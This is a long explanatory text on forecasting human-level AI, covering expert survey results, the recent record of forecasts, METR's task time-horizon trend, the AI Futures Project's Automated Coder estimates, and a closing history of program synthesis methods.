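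Forecasts depend as much on the milestone as on who is asked. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018, with 164 complete responses. Respondents estimated when AI systems would together be able to do a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. Their median estimates for a 50% chance were 10 years for half of the tasks, 25 years for 90% and 50 years for 99%. These fall at the bottom of the ten-to-thirty-year range, well inside it and far outside it. When a single system had to do 90% of the tasks, the median rose from 25 years to 32.5.

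The table compares the main polls. Figures for several of them come from AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), which the group kept updating until 2024. The distance is the median year minus the year of the poll, so it can be off by a year.

| Poll | Respondents | Median | Years ahead | Within ten to thirty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | 2022 | 50 | No |
| 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | 2040 | 31 | Just outside |
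| 2011 | 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence | 2050 | 39 | No |
| 2011–12 | Kruel's 37 interviewees | 2035 | 24 | Yes |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom, all groups | 2040 | 27 | Yes |
| 2013 | Müller and Bostrom, most cited authors | 2050 | 37 | No |
| 2016 | Expert Survey on Progress in AI | 2061 | 45 | No |
| 2018 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 90% of tasks | 2043 | 25 | Yes |
| 2018 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 99% of tasks | 2068 | 50 | No |
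| 2019 | 296 machine learning researchers | 2059 | 40 | No |
| 2022 | Expert Survey on Progress in AI | 2060 | 38 | No |
| 2023 | Expert Survey on Progress in AI | 2047 | 24 | Yes |

Before 2023, the median forecast in expert surveys was ten to thirty years away only when AGI researchers made up a large part of the sample or the milestone was set at 90% of human tasks. Non-experts gave estimates closer to that range. In a 2017 survey by Walsh, the median forecasts of AI and robotics specialists were in the 2060s, while the median for people who had read an online article about a poker-playing program was 2039.

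### Whether the date keeps receding

A common complaint about these forecasts is that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. Müller and Bostrom accepted a version of this, writing that predictions cluster around 25 years ahead no matter when one asks, though they cited the same collection of predictions that Armstrong and Sotala had used. In 2016 Muehlhauser judged from a chart of past predictions that the median predicted date had moved about one year later with each passing year.

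The poll results are consistent with his account up to that point. The middle answer was 2022 in the 1972 poll and 2061 in the 2016 Expert Survey, so the predicted date moved 39 years later over 44 years. It then stopped receding, and between the 2016 and 2023 rounds of the Expert Survey, the middle answer went from 45 years away to 24. Comparisons across the rest of the table are rougher because the samples and definitions vary.

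Even if the predicted distance had never changed, that wouldn't by itself show that the forecasts were mistaken. Suppose a forecaster thinks human-level machine intelligence depends on a discovery that has a 2.7% chance of happening in any given year. The chance of going 25 years without it is 0.973²⁵, or about one half, so her median is 25 years away. If ten years pass without the discovery, her median is still 25 years away. Her predicted date is now ten years later, but she hasn't made a mistake and has no reason to conclude that the discovery is impossible.

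A constant distance would show that forecasters had seen nothing to convince them the event was getting closer. Over a long enough period, it would also count against the forecaster's 2.7% a year, because at that rate the event has only a one-in-four chance of not happening within 50 years and a one-in-eight chance of not happening within 75. It could also mean that people choose a number that feels comfortable. Muehlhauser suspects that people with no idea of the date predict 10 to 50 years because anything longer feels overconfident unless they can name a specific obstacle.

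Some of the old forecasts were wrong. More than a quarter of the computer scientists in the 1972 poll expected computers to have adult human intelligence by 1992, but no computer came close by then.

### The record since 2025

Most forecasters up to the 1990s were too early, but in the past two years most have been too late. Todd's check of recent predictions included his own from August 2025, when he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

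His clearest cases are two benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most panelists expected. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast of experts, superforecasters and the public. AI reached 53% a year before then.

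Revenue also grew faster than superforecasters expected. They thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's prediction of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may prove too high.

Forecasts went out of date while surveys were still open. In a survey that began in April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. According to Todd, AI reached three hours in April.

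Todd blames his forecasting errors on two mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but in early 2025 he was unsure whether this would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected benchmark scores to grow by adding points, when their growth was closer to multiplication. For example, a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

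Leaders of AI companies made the opposite, smaller error of expecting advances too soon. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054, thirty years away and at the top of the usual ten-to-thirty-year range. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

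Other forecasters weren't much more accurate. In Murphy and colleagues' 2025 results, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance that this would happen by the end of 2027. He had expected AI's ability to have new ideas to lag further behind its ability to answer hard questions with known answers.

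Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and works at the evaluation organization METR, revised a forecast within two months of making it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes her January prediction that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best measured system at the time managed about five hours. In February, METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. Cotra then raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. She gave up the January forecast, although it had not yet failed, because she no longer believed that AI would still struggle with 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress at the recent speed.

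### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025, described AI automating all coding and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027. Most of its numerical predictions for 2025 were too early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own predictions by dividing the actual speed of progress on each measure by the predicted speed, so a score of 1 means on schedule. In February 2026 they put the overall score at about 0.65, and by July newer data had raised it to about 0.75. Todd, citing the group's later estimate of 0.7 to 0.9, ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

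The scenario overestimated some measures and underestimated others. It predicted that by mid-2025 AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, up from 72%, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026 the leading company, Anthropic, had revenue of about $65 billion a year, compared with a predicted $38 billion. The length of coding tasks AI could complete grew slightly faster than the forecasters' model implied, but only two-thirds as fast as on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

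A larger group of forecasters also did reasonably well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that their median forecast for benchmarks related to AI research was mostly on target. They expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. But they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, much sooner than a typical respondent to the Expert Survey.

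In 2025, people who already expected human-level machine intelligence soon were about right or somewhat early, and most others were late, so not everyone underestimates AI. The misses are also less independent than they look, because a few AI systems produced the high scores on several benchmarks and earned much of the revenue. Underestimating those systems would make many forecasts wrong at once.

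### From benchmarks to human-level intelligence

The error about mathematics is the best reason to think that forecasts of HLMI are wrong in the same way. Solving a famous open problem is a real achievement, and the researchers who predicted it for 2054 came from the same population that gave the Expert Survey its dates for HLMI. Armstrong and Sotala had used this kind of event to explain why AI is hard to predict. They argued that people can forecast work that only needs more effort and money, but that mathematicians seldom predict when someone will solve a major problem, because nobody knows when the necessary insight will come. If AI can now produce such insights, one common reason for expecting a long wait has become much weaker.

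Mathematics is unusual work, though, because people can check the answers. HLMI also covers manual work and work that is hard to grade. The wider economy also gives less reason to revise the dates. Most forecasters expected no large effect on total output or employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees they were right.

Some early AI researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intellect. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. It took forty years, and when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, general intelligence did not follow. A forecaster could have been right about chess and still have learned little about human-level machine intelligence. The comparison with current systems is imperfect, because they do a far wider range of work than Deep Blue did.

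Even if the errors carry over, the same evidence fits more than one correction. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was three to four years too late. Suppose another forecaster in August 2025 expected human-level machine intelligence in 2050 and was making the same kind of mistake. If the mistake is a fixed number of years, the corrected date is 2046 or 2047. But the mistake could be about speed. AI took 13 months to make nearly all the progress that Todd had expected to take more than five years, so it moved about five times as fast as he expected. Dividing the forecaster's 25 years by five gives a corrected date of 2030.

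Many forecasters may make neither. When Muehlhauser discussed timelines with other people, he sometimes seemed to change their minds about one part of their reasoning, such as how to interpret past failures, but their overall dates rarely changed. He suspected that the dates, perhaps including his own, had never depended on those parts.

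## Forecasting by extending measured trends

A forecaster who distrusts expert opinion can measure something about AI that has grown steadily, decide what level would amount to human-level intelligence, and calculate when the trend will reach it. Readers can check the arithmetic and replace any input they disagree with. Some inputs are still judgments, especially the choice of that level.

### Training computation and the brain

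For several years the best-known forecast of this kind was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then calculated when a developer could afford that computation, as chips became cheaper, algorithms more efficient and budgets larger. Her estimates of the computation were based on comparisons with biology. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a person who has lived for a billion seconds, or 32 years, has used about 10²⁴ of them. Evolution used perhaps 10⁴¹, counting the nervous systems of all the animals along the way. Cotra weighted several estimates of this kind, and her median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

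The two biological figures differ by seventeen powers of ten, so Cotra's forecast date depended heavily on the weights she assigned. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, partly because she was now forecasting AI that could automate research, which is a lower bar. By 2026 she was basing her software forecasts on METR's measurements of what AI systems can do.

### The length of task an AI can complete

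METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer tasks takes eight hours and requires a 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies.

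METR first hired professionals with about five years' experience and timed them on the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one, two and four hours give a length of two hours. METR had no timings for 21 of the tasks and estimated their lengths instead.

AI systems then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues describe the decline with a logistic curve. With natural logarithms, their formula for the chance of success is the same as

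P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The researchers choose the h and β that best fit each system's results.

Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of ten hours and a β of 0.86. It should succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of ten-hour tasks, 36% of 20-hour tasks and 20% of 50-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore two hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon. This ratio is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

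A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though people often take it to mean that an AI can work alone for that long. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. At a 50% horizon, the chance of success still varies widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours in METR's original measurements. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

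### How fast the horizon grows

The table gives 50% horizons for some leading systems. The first is from Kwa and colleagues, and the others are from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| System | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
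| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In their first paper, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, since 2019. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. They noticed that the most recent systems were above the long-run trend, but there were too few to be sure that growth had sped up.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) confirmed the faster growth with a revised set of 228 tasks. The doubling time was still about seven months over the whole period, but it was 131 days for systems released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

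Part of the change came from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, making the line between them steeper. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. METR considers the new set better overall but acknowledges that a different mix of tasks produces a somewhat different trend. This also explains why *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), which used the older measurements, could reasonably put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

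The human timings are another source of error. METR treats the length of each task as exactly known, although many lengths come from a few attempts or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would make them 2.3 times too long or too short. Even that error would move a forecast by only about five months if the horizon doubles every four months, since a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings.

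A deeper problem is that doubling from one hour to two may not represent as much progress as doubling from ten minutes to twenty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. He found that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

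The leading systems crossed most of that easy stretch between GPT-4 and o1, so some of their rapid growth in 2023 and 2024 may have needed little extra ability. The growth from o1's 40 minutes to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours was all beyond the easy stretch, so the stretch can't explain it. That growth amounts to about 4.2 doublings in 14 months, or one every 3.4 months.

### Running out of long tasks

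The last of those measurements is very uncertain. METR can measure a system's horizon only if its tasks include some the system can do and some it can't, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed an estimate of about 14 hours to eight or 20. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

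Longer tasks would solve this, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee points out that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and that few experienced programmers would leave their jobs for a month to try it. One attempt at a year-long task would cost at least $100,000.

On November 20, 2026, METR released new measurements, adding much longer tasks and some that require judgment (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In April, Lee had calculated that the horizon would reach a week in 2027 if it kept doubling every six or seven months. It reached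 a week sooner, which supports the faster trend. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the new figures depend less on timed work than the original ones did.

### From three hours to a work-year

In May 2026, the longest 80% horizon that METR had measured was 3.1 hours. This is a better starting point for a forecast than the 50% horizon of the same period, because METR had plenty of three-hour tasks and few long ones. If the target is a work-year of 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of about 645 (2,000/3.1), which takes about 9.3 doublings.

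If each doubling takes four months, the doublings would take 37 months in total and end in mid-2029, whereas at seven months each they would take 65 months and end in late 2031. With METR's November figure of 3.6 months, the earlier date would be about March 2029.

Even quite large disagreements about the target have a fairly small effect on the forecast date. Raising the target from one work-year to three requires 1.6 more doublings of the horizon, which adds about six months at the faster speed and eleven at the slower. But a small, persistent change in the doubling time has a large effect. If the doubling time starts at four months and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches one work-year in mid-2028. If each takes 10% longer, it reaches one work-year in early 2031.

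The shrinking doubling times, 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 months and so on, never add up to more than 40 months, so the extrapolated horizon becomes infinite by September 2029. An infinite horizon could still make sense if it means that the AI does at least as well as a human expert on tasks of any length, which is roughly what human-level ability at such tasks would require. But an extrapolation can reach that point without any evidence that real systems will.

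### Three ways to date an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's model uses a more elaborate version of this calculation. It simulates the growth of effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. To predict when an Automated Coder will arrive, the forecasters must also estimate how much effective compute it would need. In the original model, they did this by extending the relationship between effective compute and METR's time horizon to the horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need.

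They were never confident about that length, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also disagree about how much the doublings will shorten as effective compute grows, and reasonable answers give very different dates. So in August 2026 they added two other ways of choosing the requirement.

The AI Futures Project bases one forecast on AI companies' revenue. It compares revenue with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. The leading company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess what the leading company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. They expect revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold.

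If the revenue method used an invented threshold of $1 trillion a year, Anthropic would reach it around March 2028, assuming its revenue grew sixfold a year from $65 billion in September 2026. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. A company could earn $1 trillion from customer service and advertising and still need its programmers.

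The forecasters prefer a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies a programmer's useful work. An Automated Coder should correspond to a very large uplift, and they find it easier to estimate that uplift than the corresponding time horizon or revenue. However, nobody can measure uplift as directly as METR measures performance on its tasks.

### The uplift rule

The simplest version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. It assumes that the extra work AI makes possible, measured as the uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. At an uplift of 2, a programmer with AI does twice as much as before, so the extra work is 1.

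Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The extra work (the uplift minus 1) therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. On these estimates, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
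|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 4.25 | June 2029 |
| Required uplift of 10 | 3.2 | December 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |

The date is most sensitive to the present uplift and the doubling time. More than tripling the required uplift, from 10 to 32, delays the Automated Coder by only nine months. This is the main attraction of the method, because nobody has seen an Automated Coder and the required uplift is bound to be a guess. (The full model produces a median of 32. Kokotajlo used a lower figure because an AI could do every coding task while doing some of them less efficiently than a person.)

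The present uplift is more uncertain because estimates of it differ so much. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, while METR found between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study but warned that these figures were probably too low. An uplift of 1.04 would delay the Automated Coder until the spring of 2030, because the extra work (the uplift minus 1) would have to grow from 0.04 to 19.

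Kokotajlo started his estimate of the doubling time from the same staff surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026, so the extra work (uplift minus 1) grew twelvefold in seven months, doubling about every two months. He lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the AI in the later survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually capable even relative to Anthropic's own trend. He then raised it to five months, partly in deference to colleagues who had the impression that uplift had grown more slowly.

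Programmers may well exaggerate how much AI helps them. If they always report twice as much extra work as they really gain, the true figures are 0.125 and 1.5 instead of 0.25 and 3, which is still a twelvefold increase. A constant exaggeration changes the starting point but not the doubling time. However, the exaggeration may not have been constant, because the two surveys covered different groups. The earlier figure came from 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

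The full model describes how AI takes over coding tasks instead of using a fixed doubling time. The share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, and uplift grows faster as AI takes over the last of them. The model also includes growth in computing power and the human workforce, and AI's effect on the speed of AI research.

### The forecasts of April and August 2026

The AI Futures Project published two sets of dates for the Automated Coder in those months. The first came in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. Both had shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and to 4.5 for Lifland. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years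 to one.

In August Brendan Halstead gave his first forecast, and the other two moved their medians earlier again.

| Forecaster | April median | August 10th percentile | August median | August 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | None | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | Mid-2030 | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

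Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the date the simple rule gives with his own numbers. He took the full model's date and moved it one month earlier because events had been following the AI 2027 scenario at about 75% of its speed, and that pace would produce an Automated Coder in mid-2027.

Lifland trusts the model less, so he adds time for shortages of training data and for unnoticed mistakes. He was also cautious when an earlier model predicted a similar milestone for December 2028. He said 2030, which he now thinks was closer to the truth. Halstead found his own model too confident and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

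The forecasts differ much more in their tails than in their medians. Two forecasters agree that an Automated Coder could arrive in January 2027, but their 90th percentiles are twenty years apart. All three forecasters' medians are among the earliest, and an Automated Coder is a much less demanding milestone than HLMI. They revised their dates again in November.

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence that none of the three methods contains a gross error, but they are not independent. One person chose the inputs for all three, and all three use the same simulation of effective compute. The same few AI systems also set the recent benchmark records, earned the revenue and helped the programmers. The project acknowledges that its forecasters may have picked numbers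 that confirmed what they already believed. They tried not to look at results while choosing, though Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift rule before he set his own inputs.

### Where the line may bend

Extending a trend assumes that whatever caused it will continue. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post from early 2026, argues that the fast growth since 2024 has a temporary cause. Companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which an AI practices tasks and training reinforces whatever worked. They could keep multiplying this training while it used a small part of their computing budget, but not once it used a large part. The post therefore predicts a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027.

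If the horizon doubles every four months until the end of 2026 and every seven months after that, it will reach one work-year in the spring of 2031. METR's November estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months, shows no slowdown yet. The 80% horizons are more ambiguous. Commenters on the post noticed that these had returned to roughly their older, slower growth after OpenAI's o3 model, while the 50% horizons kept climbing. Some suspected that noise had inflated the latest 50% figures.

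The trend could also accelerate if AI starts to speed up AI research substantially, so the AI Futures Project includes that feedback in its model.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

Even a steady trend would describe only the tasks METR uses. Each comes with clear instructions and everything needed to complete it, and a program can usually grade the result. People who share the chart tend to forget this. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes posts that treat the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

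METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's day of work. The people it timed had never seen the projects, so its tasks resemble the work of a new hire or a freelancer. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as maintainers to make a few repairs to METR's own software, and that AI performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A task that counts as eight hours might therefore take an experienced insider about 30 to 90 minutes.

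The same correction can be applied to the work-year. If an AI must handle tasks that take an insider 2,000 hours, the horizon must double another 2.3 to 4.2 times. At four months per doubling, the forecast moves from mid-2029 to sometime between spring and late 2030.

Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks for messiness, using 16 features of real work such as limited resources and surroundings that change during the task. AI did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but it improved on both at similar rates. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the horizon also grew exponentially in areas such as self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, though from very different levels. If real work follows this pattern, AI's horizon on real work trails its benchmark horizon by a fixed number of doublings, and the forecast milestone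 will arrive a year or two later than predicted.

The evidence from November 2026 is less encouraging for that view. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports some improvement in designing evaluations, with METR rating Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" when every system a year earlier had been clearly below it. But METR has too few tasks of this kind to calculate a doubling time. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six AI models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

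The strongest challenge is Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about tasks their own staff gave to AI. At 80% success, the horizon was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam then used each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the horizon that METR's method would have given. These estimates were 41 times longer for Google's model and 33 times longer for OpenAI's.

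Those ratios may be too high. Critics replied that the index might be a poor basis for the conversion, that Anthropic might be well ahead of both companies, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even if the ratios are right, a constant gap of 33 to 41 times is only a little over five doublings. At four months per doubling, that gap moves the projected date for the work-year from mid-2029 to early 2031.

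Naam's more damaging finding is that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than extensions of METR's chart would predict. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, and employees may have started giving AI harder tasks as it improved. But if the horizon for real work doubles more slowly than METR's, no fixed correction to METR's chart will give the right date. At one doubling a year, the horizon would take about 13 years to grow from 16 minutes to 2,000 hours.

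## How a computer can write programs

Most of the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons are programming tasks, and both arguments for an early date depend on computers getting better at programming. Researchers have tried to automate programming since the early years of AI. For most of that time their systems could write only very short programs, because the number of possible programs grows quickly with length. Language models have made that problem far less severe. They have helped less with another old difficulty, stating exactly what a program should do.

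A program synthesizer has to find a program that does what the user wants, whereas a compiler translates a program that a person has already written in full. *Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017) describes a synthesizer by the kind of specification it accepts, the space of programs it considers and the way it searches that space. The specification can be given as logic, examples, tests, ordinary language, a program with gaps to fill, or a slow program that needs a faster equivalent.

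The space of candidate programs has to be large enough to contain a correct program and small enough to search. If it includes every program in a general-purpose language and users can specify anything, the problem is undecidable, so no method can solve every case. Practical synthesizers therefore limit the programs they consider or fail some of the time.

### Proving that a program exists

Deduction, one of the earliest methods, starts from a complete specification in logic. Manna and Waldinger (1978), in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, specify sorting as finding a list that is in order and is a permutation of the input. Both conditions matter. Without the second, a program that always returned an empty list would meet the specification, because an empty list is in order. For the whole-number square root of n, they ask for a whole number z such that

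z² ≤ n < (z + 1)².

If n is 10, z must be 3, since 9 ≤ 10 < 16. The formula defines the answer without giving a way to calculate it.

The synthesizer then tries to prove that a suitable output exists for every legal input. The proof must be constructive, meaning it shows how to find the output. Manna and Waldinger record the proof in a table, with one column for the program so far. In one of their examples, the goal is a number z that both a and b divide, and the program column contains z + 1. Every nonzero whole number divides 0, so replacing z with 0 achieves the goal as long as a and b are not 0. The same replacement turns z + 1 into 0 + 1. Once the goal has become "true", the column contains the finished program.

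When a program is derived from a proof, its repeated steps come from mathematical induction. For example, if the proof shows how to sort a list once everything after the first item is in order, the program calls itself to sort those later items and then inserts the first item among them.

A program derived from such a proof is certain to meet its specification. But the number of possible inferences grows exponentially, and the search for a proof may never end. Manna and Waldinger explain that the first systems of this kind, such as Cordell Green's in 1969, had trouble representing induction and therefore writing loops. One theorem prover of that period wrote a program to sort two numbers. It could write one to sort a list only after its author had reformulated the axioms, and it relied on a ready-made function for inserting an item in the right place. Manna and Waldinger's own method had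 no working implementation in 1978.

Writing the specification was just as hard. Gulwani and colleagues say that a complete formal specification was often as complicated as the program itself. Sorting is unusually easy to specify, because one line is enough. A specification for payroll software would have to include every tax rule and exception, so writing it would mean doing much of the programmer's job.

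### Working from examples

Most people find it easier to give examples than to spell out logic. With Microsoft Excel's Flash Fill, a user types the desired result for a row or two and Excel fills in the rest of the column. Gulwani (2011) presented the method in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, after studying the questions people asked on Excel help forums.

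Gulwani's synthesizer searches only programs in a small language for cutting and joining text. One such program copies everything from the first number to the end of the cell, which turns "BTR KRNL WK CORN 15Z" into "15Z". The language leaves out some common features of text patterns because including them would make the search too slow. The synthesizer finds a set of programs that fit the user's examples and ranks them. If the top-ranked program gets a row wrong, the user corrects that row, which adds another example. Each round takes less than a tenth of a second on average, and one to four rounds are usually enough.

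A more general method is to try every program in order of size. *Program Synthesis with Best-First Bottom-Up Search* (Ameen and Lelis, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny language that has the numbers from 1 to 1,000, treated as text, and one operation that joins two pieces of text. The program must produce 100010001000. A synthesizer first tries the thousand numbers on their own, then a million pairs, and then up to two billion ways of joining three numbers before it joins 1000, 1000 and 1000.

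A computer searching for a program can save some work by running each candidate and discarding any whose output it has already seen. For example, if it already has the number 111, it can discard both the program that joins 1 to 11 and the one that joins 11 to 1, because each outputs 111. Ameen and Lelis say that even with this saving, an unguided search finds only short programs.

### What guidance is worth

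Suppose a program takes 15 steps to build, with ten choices at each step. That makes 10¹⁵ possible programs. A computer that checks a million programs a second needs about 32 years to check them all. If a guide narrows each step to two choices, only 2¹⁵, or 32,768, programs remain, and the same computer checks them in about 0.03 seconds.

This works only if the guide keeps a correct choice at every step. A guide that does so 99% of the time has an 86% chance of keeping the right program through all 15 steps (0.99¹⁵). At 95%, the chance falls to 46%. Even with guidance, the number of candidates grows exponentially with program length. With two choices per step, a 50-step program again has about 10¹⁵ candidates, and searching them takes more than 30 years.

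Useful programs can be much longer than that. Gulwani and colleagues report that in 2017 the best system for shortening programs could explore a space of 10⁷⁹ candidate programs. No computer could run that many one at a time, so the system must have ruled out huge groups at once. A synthesizer would have to explore a space of 10⁵⁹⁴³ candidates to find an expert's version of MD5, a standard function that computes a short fingerprint of a file.

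Before language models became good at programming, researchers built guides that gave each program a score and tried the programs with the lowest scores first. A system called Probe starts by treating all the building blocks of its language as equally likely to appear in the solution. When it finds programs that solve some of the examples, it raises the probability of the blocks they contain and restarts the search. A block's score is −log₂ of its probability, so likelier blocks have lower scores, and a program's score is the sum of its blocks' scores. Another system, Bustle, uses a neural network to estimate how promising each program is.

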